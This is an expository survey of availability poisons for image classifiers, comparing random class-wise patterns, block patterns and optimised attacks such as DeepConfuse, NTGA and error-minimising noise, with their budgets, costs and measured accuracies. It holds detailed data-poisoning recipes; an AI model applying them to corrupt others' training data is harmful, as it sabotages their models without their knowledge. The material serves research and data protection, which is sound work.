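# Availability poisons made without a surrogate network: random class patterns, linearly separable perturbations and their cost

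## What an availability poison is and how it is measured

An availability poison is a small change to correctly labelled training data that lowers the accuracy of models trained on it. The change is too faint for a person to notice, and the harm appears only when someone runs the trained model on unaltered inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and the usual motive is to let people and companies publish their own photographs while making them useless to anyone who scrapes them for training.

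Typically, a data owner takes CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, adds a faint pattern to every image and releases the set with its labels unchanged. Somebody else downloads it and trains ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network that is the default test model in this field. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) ran this test in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*. The network classified 92.11% of unseen clean images correctly when trained on the original images, but only 12.77% when trained on the perturbed copies. Random guessing gives 10%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger photographs, accuracy fell from 66.00% to 2.26%.

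Liu and colleagues computed their patterns with a simple linear classifier, but random patterns also work. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), Tao, Feng and colleagues drew one random pattern for each class and added it to every image in that class. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.62% to 10.12%. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues used fainter random patterns, which left the same network at 18.45%.

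Researchers have not settled on a name. "Unlearnable examples", "delusive attacks", "generalization attacks" and "availability attacks" all refer to this kind of perturbation.

### The data owner and the trainer

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, assumed that the data owner can alter their images before release but cannot touch the training process or revise the images afterwards. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, assumed that the owner does not know the architecture, starting weights or training routine of the model that will be trained on the images. In Liu and colleagues' version, the trainer has the whole perturbed set but neither the clean originals nor the perturbations themselves. The trainer can otherwise use any network and any training method.

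The labels stay correct, so ordinary data cleaning, which looks for mislabelled examples, finds nothing to remove. Tao and colleagues point out that the perturbed set would be just as harmful if experts relabelled every image. If every image is suspicious, filtering out the suspicious ones would leave no training data.

In the standard test, every training image is perturbed. *Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) justifies this with the example of an organisation that releases internal data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipient to build a working model from it. Fowl and colleagues had in mind social media companies, which could perturb all their users' pictures before displaying them. A single user cannot perturb everyone's pictures. Huang and colleagues assume the data owner holds only part of the training data, but their main experiments perturb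 all of it, and the effect on overall accuracy mostly vanishes once the trainer has enough clean images from elsewhere.

These papers use "attacker" and "defender" in opposite ways. For Tao and colleagues, the attacker perturbs the data and the defender trains on it. For Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, the defender is a person protecting photographs, and in the 2026 paper the attacker is whoever scrapes them. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, follow the second usage and call a method for learning from perturbed data an "attack", where Tao and colleagues would call it a defence. The two usages differ on who is in the wrong, but the technical problem is the same. The terms "data owner" and "trainer" avoid the ambiguity.

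### How it differs from other poisoning

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The 2023 edition of the catalogue of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, lists availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning under separate headings.

An availability poison lowers a model's accuracy across all clean inputs, and nobody has to do anything at test time. Targeted poisoning aims to make the model misclassify particular test inputs, such as one chosen photograph, while it handles everything else normally. A backdoor ties some behaviour to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, which the attacker later presents to the finished model. Huang and colleagues ruled backdoors out as a way to protect data because a backdoored model stays accurate on clean inputs.

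Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, name two further differences between availability poisons and backdoors: the poisons' perturbations are imperceptible, and advanced methods use a different one for every example, whereas a backdoor trigger recurs across many. The second difference does not hold for the random patterns of Tao and colleagues, which recur across a whole class and so work almost like triggers. They differ from a backdoor in that the clean test images lack the pattern, so a model that relies on it has no basis for classifying them.

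Feng and colleagues contrasted availability poisons for deep networks with older work on poisoning, where the usual constraint was to change as few examples as possible. An availability poison may change every example, but only by a limited amount.

### The objective, and why nobody solves it directly

Write $x_i$ for a training image, $y_i$ for its label and $\delta_i$ for the perturbation that the data owner adds to it. The trainer fits a model $f$ with weights $\theta$ by minimising a loss $L$, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The owner wants the perturbations that solve

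$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f(x;\theta^*),\,y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i), \qquad \|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon .$$

The second line describes the trainer, who finds the weights that fit the perturbed images best. The first line describes the owner, who wants those weights to do as badly as possible on clean examples from the distribution $D$. The bound $\epsilon$ keeps each perturbation faint. Feng and colleagues posed a version of this problem for deep networks in 2019, and most later authors state it in nearly the same form. Tao and colleagues also rule out changes to the correct labels by counting any change of label as an infinite distance.

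For simple models, such as a support vector machine, the inner problem has an exact solution that the owner can use. A deep network has no such solution. The owner could in principle differentiate through the whole training run, but as Fowl and colleagues explain, each step on the perturbations would require unrolling the entire run and propagating gradients back through it. With the settings that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used in 2022, 100 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 128, one run takes about 39,000 weight updates.

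A second obstacle is that the objective depends on $f$, and the owner does not know what $f$ will be. More computing power would not remove this obstacle.

The owner usually gets around both difficulties by training a surrogate network to stand in for the trainer's unknown model. The owner then replaces the full problem with one that takes less computation, finds the perturbations by gradient steps on the surrogate, and hopes that they carry over to other networks. The optimised attacks of 2019 to 2021 differ mainly in what they substitute for the full problem. The maker of a surrogate-free poison instead draws patterns from random numbers or a fixed rule, without calculating any network's loss, so there is no mismatch between a surrogate and the real model. But the maker also has no optimisation result to suggest that the pattern should work, so its strength on a given network has to be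 tested.

### Class-wise and sample-wise patterns

A class-wise perturbation is one pattern shared by all the examples of a class, so $\delta_i$ depends only on the label $y_i$. A sample-wise perturbation is a different pattern for each example. CIFAR-10 needs ten class-wise patterns or 50,000 sample-wise ones.

Random noise does little harm when it is drawn separately for each image. Fowl and colleagues reported in 2021 that ResNet-18 reached 90.52% accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 with random noise, against 94.56% on clean data, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite about 90% as the known result for noise drawn per image. If all cats instead share one noise pattern and all ships share another, the pattern predicts the label and accuracy collapses.

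Class-wise patterns take little compute to make, but a trainer can recover them. Averaging the images of a class gives an estimate of its pattern, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues noted in 2022. If one clean original leaks, subtracting it from its released copy gives the pattern used on every other image in the class. Yu and colleagues gave this as their reason for preferring sample-wise perturbations.

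The usual explanation for why availability poisons work is that the perturbation acts as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in clean test data. Shortcuts also occur naturally, but a poison adds one deliberately, and it is much fainter. As an example of a natural shortcut, Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which image models failed to recognise cows once the grass behind them was gone.

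Some shortcuts are simple enough for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Perturbations are linearly separable if such a classifier can predict the class from the perturbation alone. Anyone with the clean data can easily test this. They subtract each clean image from its perturbed version, label the difference with the image's class, fit a linear classifier to all the differences and record the percentage it classifies correctly. In 2021 Yu and colleagues got between 91.5% and 100% on the perturbations of four optimised attacks. The same kind of classifier reached 49.9% on the clean images, so the high scores are not an artefact of fitting many weights.

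A poison can be effective without being linearly separable, however. In 2023 Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran the test on autoregressive noise, an effective surrogate-free poison in which each pixel value follows from its neighbours by a fixed rule. The linear classifier scored 39.58%, below the 53.88% they measured on clean images.

### Reading an accuracy figure

The standard measure is clean test accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly after training on perturbed data. Lower accuracy means a stronger poison. Liu and colleagues remark that the evaluation criteria are not yet unified. Differences in these criteria can affect comparisons between reported results.

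Papers differ on how to judge accuracy below chance. Fowl and colleagues drove ResNet-18 down to 6.25% in 2021 and counted that as a better result than 10%. Liu and colleagues treat the figure closest to 10% as the best in their comparison tables. Their approach has some merit, since a ten-class model that scores well under 10% is wrong in a systematic way and must have learned something about the classes.

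The measured effect also depends on when in training accuracy is measured. Huang and colleagues found in 2021 that class-wise random noise became effective only from about the fifteenth epoch, so stopping earlier gave a much better model. The 2023 experiments showed the same early peak before accuracy fell to chance. Reporting only the final accuracy hides this peak. The training recipe also changes the baseline. Liu and colleagues reached 91.45% accuracy when training on clean CIFAR-10 with the usual random crops and flips, but only 83.93% without them.

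Low accuracy does not prove that the model learned nothing. A classifier like ResNet-18 has many layers that extract features and a last layer that turns them into a class. In 2023 Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze the feature layers of poisoned networks and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy reached 66.79% with features from a network trained on class-wise random noise, compared with 35.97% with features from an untrained network. The result does not show that the poison fails under the threat model, because the 66.79% comes from the best checkpoint of the run and the trainer would not have 5,000 clean images. It does weaken the claim that the data are "unlearnable". Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *SoK* that accuracy in a model's current state is a shallow measure and that evaluations should also check how easily the model recovers.

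### Budgets

The perturbation budget is the largest change that the data owner may make to an example. Authors state it in two ways, which do not convert exactly into each other.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it consists of $d$ = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, scaled here from 0 to 1. The first kind of budget uses the L∞ norm and caps the change to each number separately. The usual cap is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files. Huang and colleagues adopted it from research on adversarial examples, where it is considered imperceptible to people. The second kind uses the L2 norm and caps the length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

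Under the 8/255 limit, a perturbation is longest when it changes all 3,072 numbers by the full amount. Its L2 length is then √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Yu and colleagues set the budget for LSP, their synthetic linearly separable perturbations, at an L2 length of √3,072 × 6/255, or about 1.30. Autoregressive noise has an L2 length of 1.0. Dividing these lengths by √3,072 gives the typical change per number.

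| Poison | Stated budget | Largest L2 length on CIFAR-10 | Typical change per value at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most optimised attacks | 8/255 per value | about 1.74 | 8/255 |
| LSP | L2, √d × 6/255 | about 1.30 | 6/255 |
| Autoregressive noise | L2, 1.0 | 1.00 | about 4.6/255 |

So the published attacks use different budgets, and the surrogate-free ones in the table have the shorter maximum length. They are not strictly weaker, though, because an L2 budget lets the owner concentrate the change. A perturbation of length 1.0 could take a single colour value from zero to its maximum, which a cap of 8/255 forbids. Two other surrogate-free methods originally had no fixed budget. One alters a single pixel by any amount, and the other filters the whole image. Liu and colleagues list LSP with an L2 budget of 1 and say that they follow the original settings, but Yu and colleagues' own formula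 gives 1.30.

Differences of this size can change a result greatly. In 2021, Fowl and colleagues' optimised attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25% with a budget of 8/255, but only to 40.14% with 4/255. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave all the poisons in their 2022 comparison the same L2 length. Halving that length from 1.0 to 0.5 raised accuracy from 11.75% to 14.28% under autoregressive noise, and from 18.45% to 93.76%, about what clean data gives, under class-wise random noise. Yet a year earlier Tao and colleagues had found random class patterns highly effective at a length of 0.5 on a different network, VGG-16, so the budget alone does not determine how strong a random pattern is.

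## 2019 to 2021: attacks that optimise each perturbation on a network

Papers on surrogate-free poisons usually compare them with four optimised attacks published between 2019 and 2021, all of which rely on gradients. A forward pass through a network turns an image into a prediction and a loss. A backward pass then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and training uses this to adjust the weights. A data owner can instead hold the weights fixed and apply the same calculation to the pixels, to find which faint changes to an image would raise or lower the loss.

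Three of the four attacks use the same update rule, projected gradient descent:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta \pm \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

Every colour value moves up or down by a fixed step $\alpha$ according to the gradient, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ trims any change that exceeds the budget. A plus sign raises the loss and a minus sign lowers it.

### DeepConfuse: training a noise generator

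In 2019, Feng and colleagues tackled the two-level objective almost as written. Their method, known as DeepConfuse (or L2C, after the paper's title), uses two networks. A classifier stands in for the trainer's model, and a generator takes an image and outputs the noise to add to it. They looked for the generator whose noise leaves the classifier with the highest loss on clean images.

Simply alternating between the two networks did not converge, so they borrowed a stabilising trick from reinforcement learning and updated a copy of the generator. One trial runs as follows:

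1. Give the classifier new random weights and copy the generator.
2. Take a batch of images, add the copy's noise, and calculate where one training step on that batch would move the classifier's weights.
3. Measure the loss of these hypothetical weights on clean images, and adjust the copy to make that loss higher.
4. Train the classifier for one real step on the batch with the original generator's noise.
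5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new batches, then replace the generator with its copy.

Feng and colleagues avoid differentiating through the whole training run by looking one step ahead, but they still have to train a new classifier in each of their 500 trials.

The procedure follows from the definition of the goal, so it needs no theory of why the noise works. Feng and colleagues afterwards proposed that the classifier overfits to the noise. To test this, they fed the classifier the noise alone, and it predicted the correct labels for 72.98% to 95.15% of test examples across three datasets. They suggested that, because deep networks behave roughly linearly, the noise accounts for most of the reduction in training loss.

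### NTGA: replacing the training run with a formula

Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, kept the same goal but avoided training a classifier. They used a result about infinitely wide networks. For such a network, a function called the neural tangent kernel gives a similarity score for any two images, and the score stays constant during training. The average prediction of these networks after training for time $t$ then has an exact formula:

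$$\bar f(X_v;t) = K_{vn}K_{nn}^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta K_{nn}t}\big)Y_n$$

Here $K_{nn}$ holds the similarity scores among the $n$ perturbed training images, $K_{vn}$ holds those between held-out clean images and the training images, $Y_n$ holds the training labels, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $I$ is the identity matrix. The perturbations enter the formula only through the scores, so the data owner can differentiate the loss on the held-out images directly with respect to the perturbations. Yuan and Wu took ten gradient steps to increase that loss.

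They argued that the result should transfer because the formula describes a population of randomly initialised networks rather than one set of weights. They also found that wider networks have a smoother loss surface, which should help the search find perturbations that work on other networks. They call the attack agnostic to the target model, but it still uses a surrogate, since the owner must choose an architecture from which to derive the kernel.

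The matrix $K_{nn}$ grows with the square of the number of images, so Yuan and Wu split CIFAR-10 into blocks of 4,000 and solved each block separately. Larger blocks gave stronger poisons. In their 2021 tests, ResNet-18 reached 89.78% accuracy with blocks of one image, 49.61% with blocks of 1,000 and 39.68% with blocks of 4,000. They concluded that each perturbation contributes a small part of a pattern across the set.

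The choice of $t$ also matters. With finite values from 1 to 4,096, ResNet-18's accuracy was between 36.53% and 39.72%. With $t$ set to infinity, it was 89.90%, close to the 91.92% on clean data. The infinite setting works best against a network that trains for a very long time, but in practice training stops earlier. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) found that several newer attacks protect data better than NTGA.

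### Error-minimising noise: leaving nothing to learn

Huang and colleagues dropped the clean-data loss from the objective. They look for noise that makes the training loss as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

Both minimisations reduce the same loss, one by changing the surrogate's weights $\theta$ and the other by changing the images. Huang and colleagues reasoned that a network learns from its errors, so it has "nothing" to learn from an image if the noise has already brought that image's loss close to zero.

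For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues start with an untrained ResNet-18 as the surrogate and train it for ten batches on the images with their current noise. They then freeze the network and update each image's noise with 20 gradient steps to lower the loss on that image. They repeat the two stages until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. The surrogate must not train for long between rounds. They give no detailed reason for this, but a well-trained surrogate would presumably already have a low loss from the images' real content, so the noise could lower it only slightly.

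Their class-wise version builds one shared pattern per class by adding up the changes over all the images of that class, taking one step per image in each round. It needs only 20% of the training images, and the loop stops once the error rate falls below 10%. They attributed this version's effect to the correlation between the shared pattern and the label, and applied the "nothing to learn" argument only to sample-wise noise, which they thought had no such explicit correlation.

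### Adversarial poisoning: features of the wrong class

Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial examples, images altered to fool a finished network, also make strong training poisons. They first train a surrogate on clean data, for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10, and then freeze its weights at $\theta^*$. An epoch is one pass through the training set. The untargeted version moves each image away from its correct label by maximising the surrogate's loss:

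$$\max_{\delta}\sum_i L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),y_i\big)$$

The class-targeted version moves each image towards a chosen wrong label $g(y_i)$ by minimising the loss for that label:

$$\min_{\delta}\sum_i L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),g(y_i)\big)$$

The rule $g$ maps each class to a different one, for example by adding three to the class number. Papers that include the attack in comparisons often call the targeted version TAP (targeted adversarial poisoning). In both versions, the released image keeps its correct label.

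Fowl and colleagues took up to 250 gradient steps per image. In their 2021 tests of the untargeted attack, more steps lowered ResNet-18's accuracy, from 16.53% after 50 steps to 9.87% after 100 and 6.25% after 250. The targeted attack was far stronger on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, leaving 1.45% accuracy compared with 36.63% for the untargeted one. They suspect that untargeted steps push most images towards a few classes, which makes the added features less useful for telling labels apart.

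Fowl and colleagues argue that the perturbation adds features of the wrong class. Suppose the owner perturbs dog photographs until the surrogate classifies them as cats. The trainer's network learns to associate the faint cat features with the label "dog", so it classifies clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues found this pattern of confusion in the poisoned networks. When they relabelled the perturbed images with the surrogate's predictions and trained again, accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the perturbations must contain real information about the classes.

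The attack's effectiveness depends on the surrogate. ResNet-18 reached 18.53% accuracy when trained on images perturbed using a VGG19 surrogate, about three times its accuracy when the surrogate was also a ResNet-18. Poisons made with a surrogate hardened against adversarial examples were almost useless, leaving accuracy at 81.79%. The owner also needs clean data to train the surrogate, but can then perturb images one at a time as they arrive, whereas error-minimising noise needs the whole set at once.

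### Opposite objectives, similar results

Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise and Fowl and colleagues' untargeted adversarial poisoning use the same update rule with opposite signs. The first lowers the loss and the second raises it, yet both attacks work. In Fowl and colleagues' 2021 comparison, error-minimising noise left ResNet-18 at 19.85% accuracy, far below the accuracy it reaches when trained on clean data.

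Neither explanation covers the other attack. If a network learns little from images with a low loss, it should learn more from images with a high loss, and adversarial poisons should be excellent training data. Adversarial poisons do not stop the network from training either. Fowl and colleagues' poisoned ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the clean originals. Their own explanation, that the perturbations contain features of a wrong class, does not cover error-minimising noise. That noise pushes an image towards its correct label, so there is no obvious reason for it to contain such features.

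Huang and colleagues reported that error-maximising noise on individual images, made with 20 gradient steps against a pretrained ResNet-18, did not stop networks from learning, which conflicts with Fowl and colleagues' results. The number of steps probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Fowl and colleagues found that a single-step attack left 76.35% accuracy, against 16.53% for 50 steps. They also simulated random crops and flips while computing their noise, but leaving this out changed accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points on each of the five networks they tested. Chance may also have played a part, since they found that some untargeted poisons were much weaker than others depending on the starting noise.

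The two objectives are mathematically compatible because each refers to the loss of a different network. Huang and colleagues lower the loss of a surrogate that has barely trained, while Fowl and colleagues raise the loss of one that has finished training on clean data, and a single perturbation could do both. This doesn't explain why both methods ruin a third network that differs from both surrogates. Yu and colleagues cite this puzzle as their reason for looking for a property that all the perturbations share, and they found linear separability.

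### REM, SEP and SEM

Three later variants appear often in comparisons. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced REM, robust error-minimising noise, which is designed to survive adversarial training, in which the trainer adds worst-case perturbations to the images. REM lowers the loss that remains after such a perturbation, so its objective has a maximisation inside the two minimisations. SEP, self-ensemble protection, computes the noise on several checkpoints from one surrogate's training instead of on a single finished network. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced SEM, stable error-minimising noise, which keeps REM's adversarially trained surrogate but fits the noise against random perturbations instead of worst-case ones.

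### Counting the passes

Counting forward and backward passes shows which parts of an attack take the most computation. One gradient step on an image takes one forward and one backward pass, counted here as a pair. Training a network for 100 epochs, as Fowl and colleagues did with their test networks, takes 100 pairs per image.

Adversarial poisoning needs 290 pairs of forward and backward passes per image: 40 to train the surrogate and 250 to compute the noise. Each restart from new random noise adds another 250. An owner with a pretrained surrogate saves the first 40 but still needs the 250 for the noise.

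Huang and colleagues' sample-wise noise takes 20 forward-backward pairs per image in each round, and rounds repeat until the error rate falls far enough. They estimated the total computation at 60% of an ordinary training run, which lasted 60 epochs in their tests, so each image would need about 36 pairs, or roughly two rounds. Fu and colleagues' reimplementation needs about 151 pairs per image. They ran 5,000 batches of 128 images, so each image came up 12.8 times on average, with ten steps on the noise and one on the surrogate each time. Ten final steps then produced the released noise.

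REM needs more pairs, about 7,700 per image. Each time an image came up, Fu and colleagues took ten steps on the noise. For each step they sampled five random crops or flips, and for each of those they used ten pairs to find the worst-case perturbation and one to get the gradient, which makes 550 pairs. Updating the surrogate takes another 11, for 561 per appearance. The total covers 12.8 appearances and a final search with the same settings. With the same step counts, SEM would need 61 pairs per appearance because it skips the inner search while fitting the noise.

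DeepConfuse needs at least three forward-backward pairs through the classifier each time it processes an image during training: one for the hypothetical training step, one for the clean loss and one for the real step. It also runs the generator and differentiates through the hypothetical step. Even if each of the 500 trials went through the data only once, training would take at least 1,500 pairs per image. Once trained, the generator perturbs an image in a single forward pass.

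NTGA runs no network, so this count does not apply to it. In each of its ten steps, it compares an image with the 4,000 images in its block, giving 40,000 similarity scores per image, not counting comparisons with held-out images. Each step also differentiates through the inverse and the exponential of a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix.

| Attack | What the owner trains first | Approximate work per CIFAR-10 image |
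|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | Classifier and generator together | 1,500 pairs or more, if each trial covers the data once |
| NTGA | Nothing | 40,000 similarity scores, plus matrix operations |
| Error-minimising noise, original settings | Surrogate, in short bursts | 36 pairs, estimated from its relative cost |
| Error-minimising noise, 2022 reimplementation | Surrogate, alongside the noise | 151 pairs |
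| Adversarial poisoning | Surrogate, on clean data | 290 pairs with one start |
| REM | Surrogate, with adversarial training | 7,700 pairs |

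## 2021: one random pattern per class

Random class patterns entered this research as a test case. In 2021 Tao and colleagues were studying a defence, adversarial training, and wrote five attacks to try it on, which they labelled P1 to P5. Four of them compute perturbations by gradient steps on a trained classifier. P5, "universal random perturbations", is class-wise random noise and needs no network. For CIFAR-10, the data owner does the following:

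1. Draw 3,072 random numbers for each of the ten classes, one for every colour value in an image.
2. Scale each pattern to the budget.
3. Add the pattern of each class to every image of that class, and leave the labels alone.

For the usual limit of 8/255, Tao and colleagues drew every number uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255, so the patterns already met the limit. For an L2 limit, they drew the numbers from a normal distribution, then shrank the pattern to the permitted length. Generating the poison took 0.1 minutes.

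The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 in their 2021 tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | One pattern per | Needs a trained network | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | – | – | 94.62% |
| DeepConfuse (L2C) | image | yes | 15.76% |
| P1, towards a wrong class | image | yes | 15.70% |
| P2, towards the correct class | image | yes | 61.35% |
| P3, towards a wrong class | class | yes | 9.40% |
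| P4, towards the correct class | class | yes | 13.58% |
| P5, random | class | no | 10.12% |

Sharing a pattern across a class mattered more in these tests than optimising it. P2 and P4 have the same objective, but accuracy was 61.35% with P2, which gives each image its own perturbation, and 13.58% with P4, which uses one for the whole class. Among the three shared patterns, P3 beat the random pattern, P5, by only 0.72 percentage points, and P4 did worse than P5. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap between P3 and P5 may be due to chance.

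Later tests confirmed the result for random patterns. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 10.03% with ResNet-18, and Zhu, Yu and Gao measured 10.46% in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*. Both groups changed every colour value up or down at random by exactly 8/255, whereas Tao and colleagues had changed each value by a random amount up to 8/255. The later patterns therefore have an L2 norm of 1.74, compared with about 1.0 for the original ones.

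### The exception: DenseNet-121

Tao and colleagues also tested the attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5. They trained five networks on the perturbed data: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The random patterns worked on all of them except DenseNet-121.

They tentatively explained this by simplicity bias, the tendency of a trained network to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels and neglect more complex ones. They suggested that DenseNet-121 might have little of this bias towards random patterns, but did not investigate further.

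Another experiment in their paper shows that DenseNet-121 does have a simplicity bias in some settings. They used a two-class dataset in which each image has a handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 photograph, a zero with every car and a one with every truck. DenseNet-121 classified 100.0% of the test images correctly, but only 48.8% after they randomised the digits, which is no better than guessing, so it was not using the photographs. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 behaved the same way.

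DenseNet-121 can also learn a faint pattern that a whole class shares. In 2021, Huang and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 95.12% to 14.71% with class-wise error-minimising noise at 8/255. That noise was optimised, and its budget was larger.

The budget may be the better explanation. A length of 0.5 is about half that of the uniform patterns Tao and colleagues used at 8/255, and random patterns of length 0.5 had almost no effect on ResNet-18 in the 2022 experiments on autoregressive noise. Patterns this faint may be close to the point where they stop working, so the architecture or training recipe could determine whether they work. Testing random patterns on DenseNet-121 at 8/255 would help separate the two explanations.

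### Why a fresh pattern for each image does little

Huang and colleagues used uniform random noise within 8/255 as a baseline in 2021. As in the tests by Fowl and colleagues, noise drawn separately for each image did not stop ResNet-18 from learning, but noise drawn once for each class eventually did.

The difference follows from how the owner draws the noise. When the owner draws a separate pattern for each image, the draw doesn't depend on the label, so the pattern does not help to predict the class. A large network could still memorise which of the 50,000 patterns goes with which label, but each memorised pattern would help with only one image, while learning from the visible content lowers the loss on many images at once.

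Uniform noise within 8/255 has a typical size of about 4.6 steps on the 0–255 scale. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If each image has its own noise, the noise mostly cancels in the class average, leaving about 0.07 of a step. If all 5,000 share one pattern, the average contains that pattern at full strength.

Huang and colleagues pointed out that class-wise noise, besides correlating with the label, breaks the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. They also suggested that the noise exploits deep networks' tendency to pick up high-frequency detail, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next.

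### Patterns made of coloured blocks

Huang and colleagues had found that early stopping weakens noise that varies from pixel to pixel. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) looked for patterns that early stopping would not weaken. They divided the image into a few blocks and gave each block one random colour per class.

For the version called Regions-4, the owner draws four random colours for each class. The red, green and blue values of each colour are each either −8/255 or +8/255 with equal chance. Each colour fills a 16 × 16 block, and the four blocks tile the 32 × 32 image. With 1,024 blocks instead of four, every pixel has its own colour, which is ordinary class-wise random noise.

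Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on 25 different poisons and recorded two accuracies on clean test images: the highest during training and the one at the end. A selection of their 2022 results:

| Poison | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 block | 75.83% | 74.79% |
| 2 blocks | 34.96% | 31.14% |
| 4 blocks (Regions-4) | 24.51% | 11.45% |
| 16 blocks | 24.54% | 20.32% |
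| 64 blocks | 33.21% | 13.00% |
| 1,024 blocks (random noise) | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 33.22% | 19.19% |
| Targeted adversarial poisoning, 250 steps | 57.30% | 8.15% |

Regions-4 had the lowest peak accuracy of all 25 poisons, including the optimised ones. By final accuracy, it looks about as strong as random noise and slightly weaker than targeted adversarial poisoning, so its advantage appears only if the trainer can stop at the best epoch.

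The single block fails at least partly because three values with two options each allow only eight colours, too few for ten classes, whereas four blocks allow 4,096 patterns. Ten random draws from eight colours yield about six different ones on average, and the network still has to use the image content to tell apart the classes that share a colour. A uniform tint also resembles an ordinary change in lighting.

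The main finding of the 2022 paper is that networks reached lower peak accuracy on clean images when they fitted the poisoned data sooner. For each poison, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recorded the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.5. They concluded that a poison should be easy to learn early in training, and that researchers should compare poisons by peak accuracy. The evidence is a correlation on one dataset and one network, and they acknowledged that the 0.5 threshold was arbitrary. The relationship is plausible, though, because once a network has fitted the labels using the pattern, learning the images would do little to reduce its loss further.

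Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found further evidence of this in 2023, when they retrained the last layer of poisoned networks. The best accuracy was 48.09% for Regions-4 and 66.79% for random noise, so networks learned less about the images themselves under Regions-4 than under random noise.

Early stopping at the peak works if the trainer's validation images are clean. If the trainer instead sets aside part of the released data for validation, those images contain the patterns too. Accuracy on them can then be high even when accuracy on clean images is low, so the trainer would see no reason to stop. In 2023 tests by Zhu and colleagues, a network trained with class-wise random noise correctly classified 100.0% of held-out perturbed images but only 10.46% of clean ones.

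Regions-4 has a cost in visibility. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues described the blocks as slightly perceptible, even though they respect the 8/255 limit.

They also tried smooth, low-frequency patterns in 2022, on the theory that networks favour them. These did worse than the blocks, with peak accuracies between 43.36% and 75.96%. Blocks of intermediate size beat both the smoothest patterns and pixel-by-pixel noise, so the results do not fit a general preference for either low or high frequencies. The comparison between smooth patterns and blocks is not quite even, because a smooth wave reaches the 8/255 limit only at its peaks and so has a smaller L2 norm than a block pattern, which reaches the limit everywhere.

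### Why a faint pattern is easy to find

A change of 8/255 is small compared with the variation in natural images, but a classifier can combine evidence from thousands of colour values. The calculation below is only an illustration and uses a rough figure for the variation in photographs.

Let $v$ be the pattern of one class, with each of its $d$ values equal to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. Let $x$ be a clean image after subtracting the average image, and let σ be the typical spread of its colour values. To look for the pattern, multiply each value of the perturbed image by the matching value of $v$ and add up the products. This is a projection onto the pattern:

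$$\langle x+v,\,v\rangle=\langle x,v\rangle+d\,\epsilon^2$$

The term $d\epsilon^2$ is the signal. Every colour value contributes $\epsilon^2$ to it, because $\epsilon\times\epsilon$ and $(-\epsilon)\times(-\epsilon)$ are both positive. The term $\langle x,v\rangle$ comes from the image content. Its parts have random signs and largely cancel, so its typical size is only $\epsilon\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Dividing the signal by this spread gives

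$$\frac{d\,\epsilon^2}{\epsilon\sqrt{d}\,\sigma}=\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}.$$

If σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the pattern is only an eighth as large as the natural variation in a single colour value. A CIFAR-10 image has $d$ = 3,072, so the signal is about 3.0 and the spread about 0.43, a ratio of about 7. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has $d$ = 150,528, and the ratio is about 49. At a fixed limit per colour value, the pattern is easier to detect in larger images, although it looks no stronger to a person.

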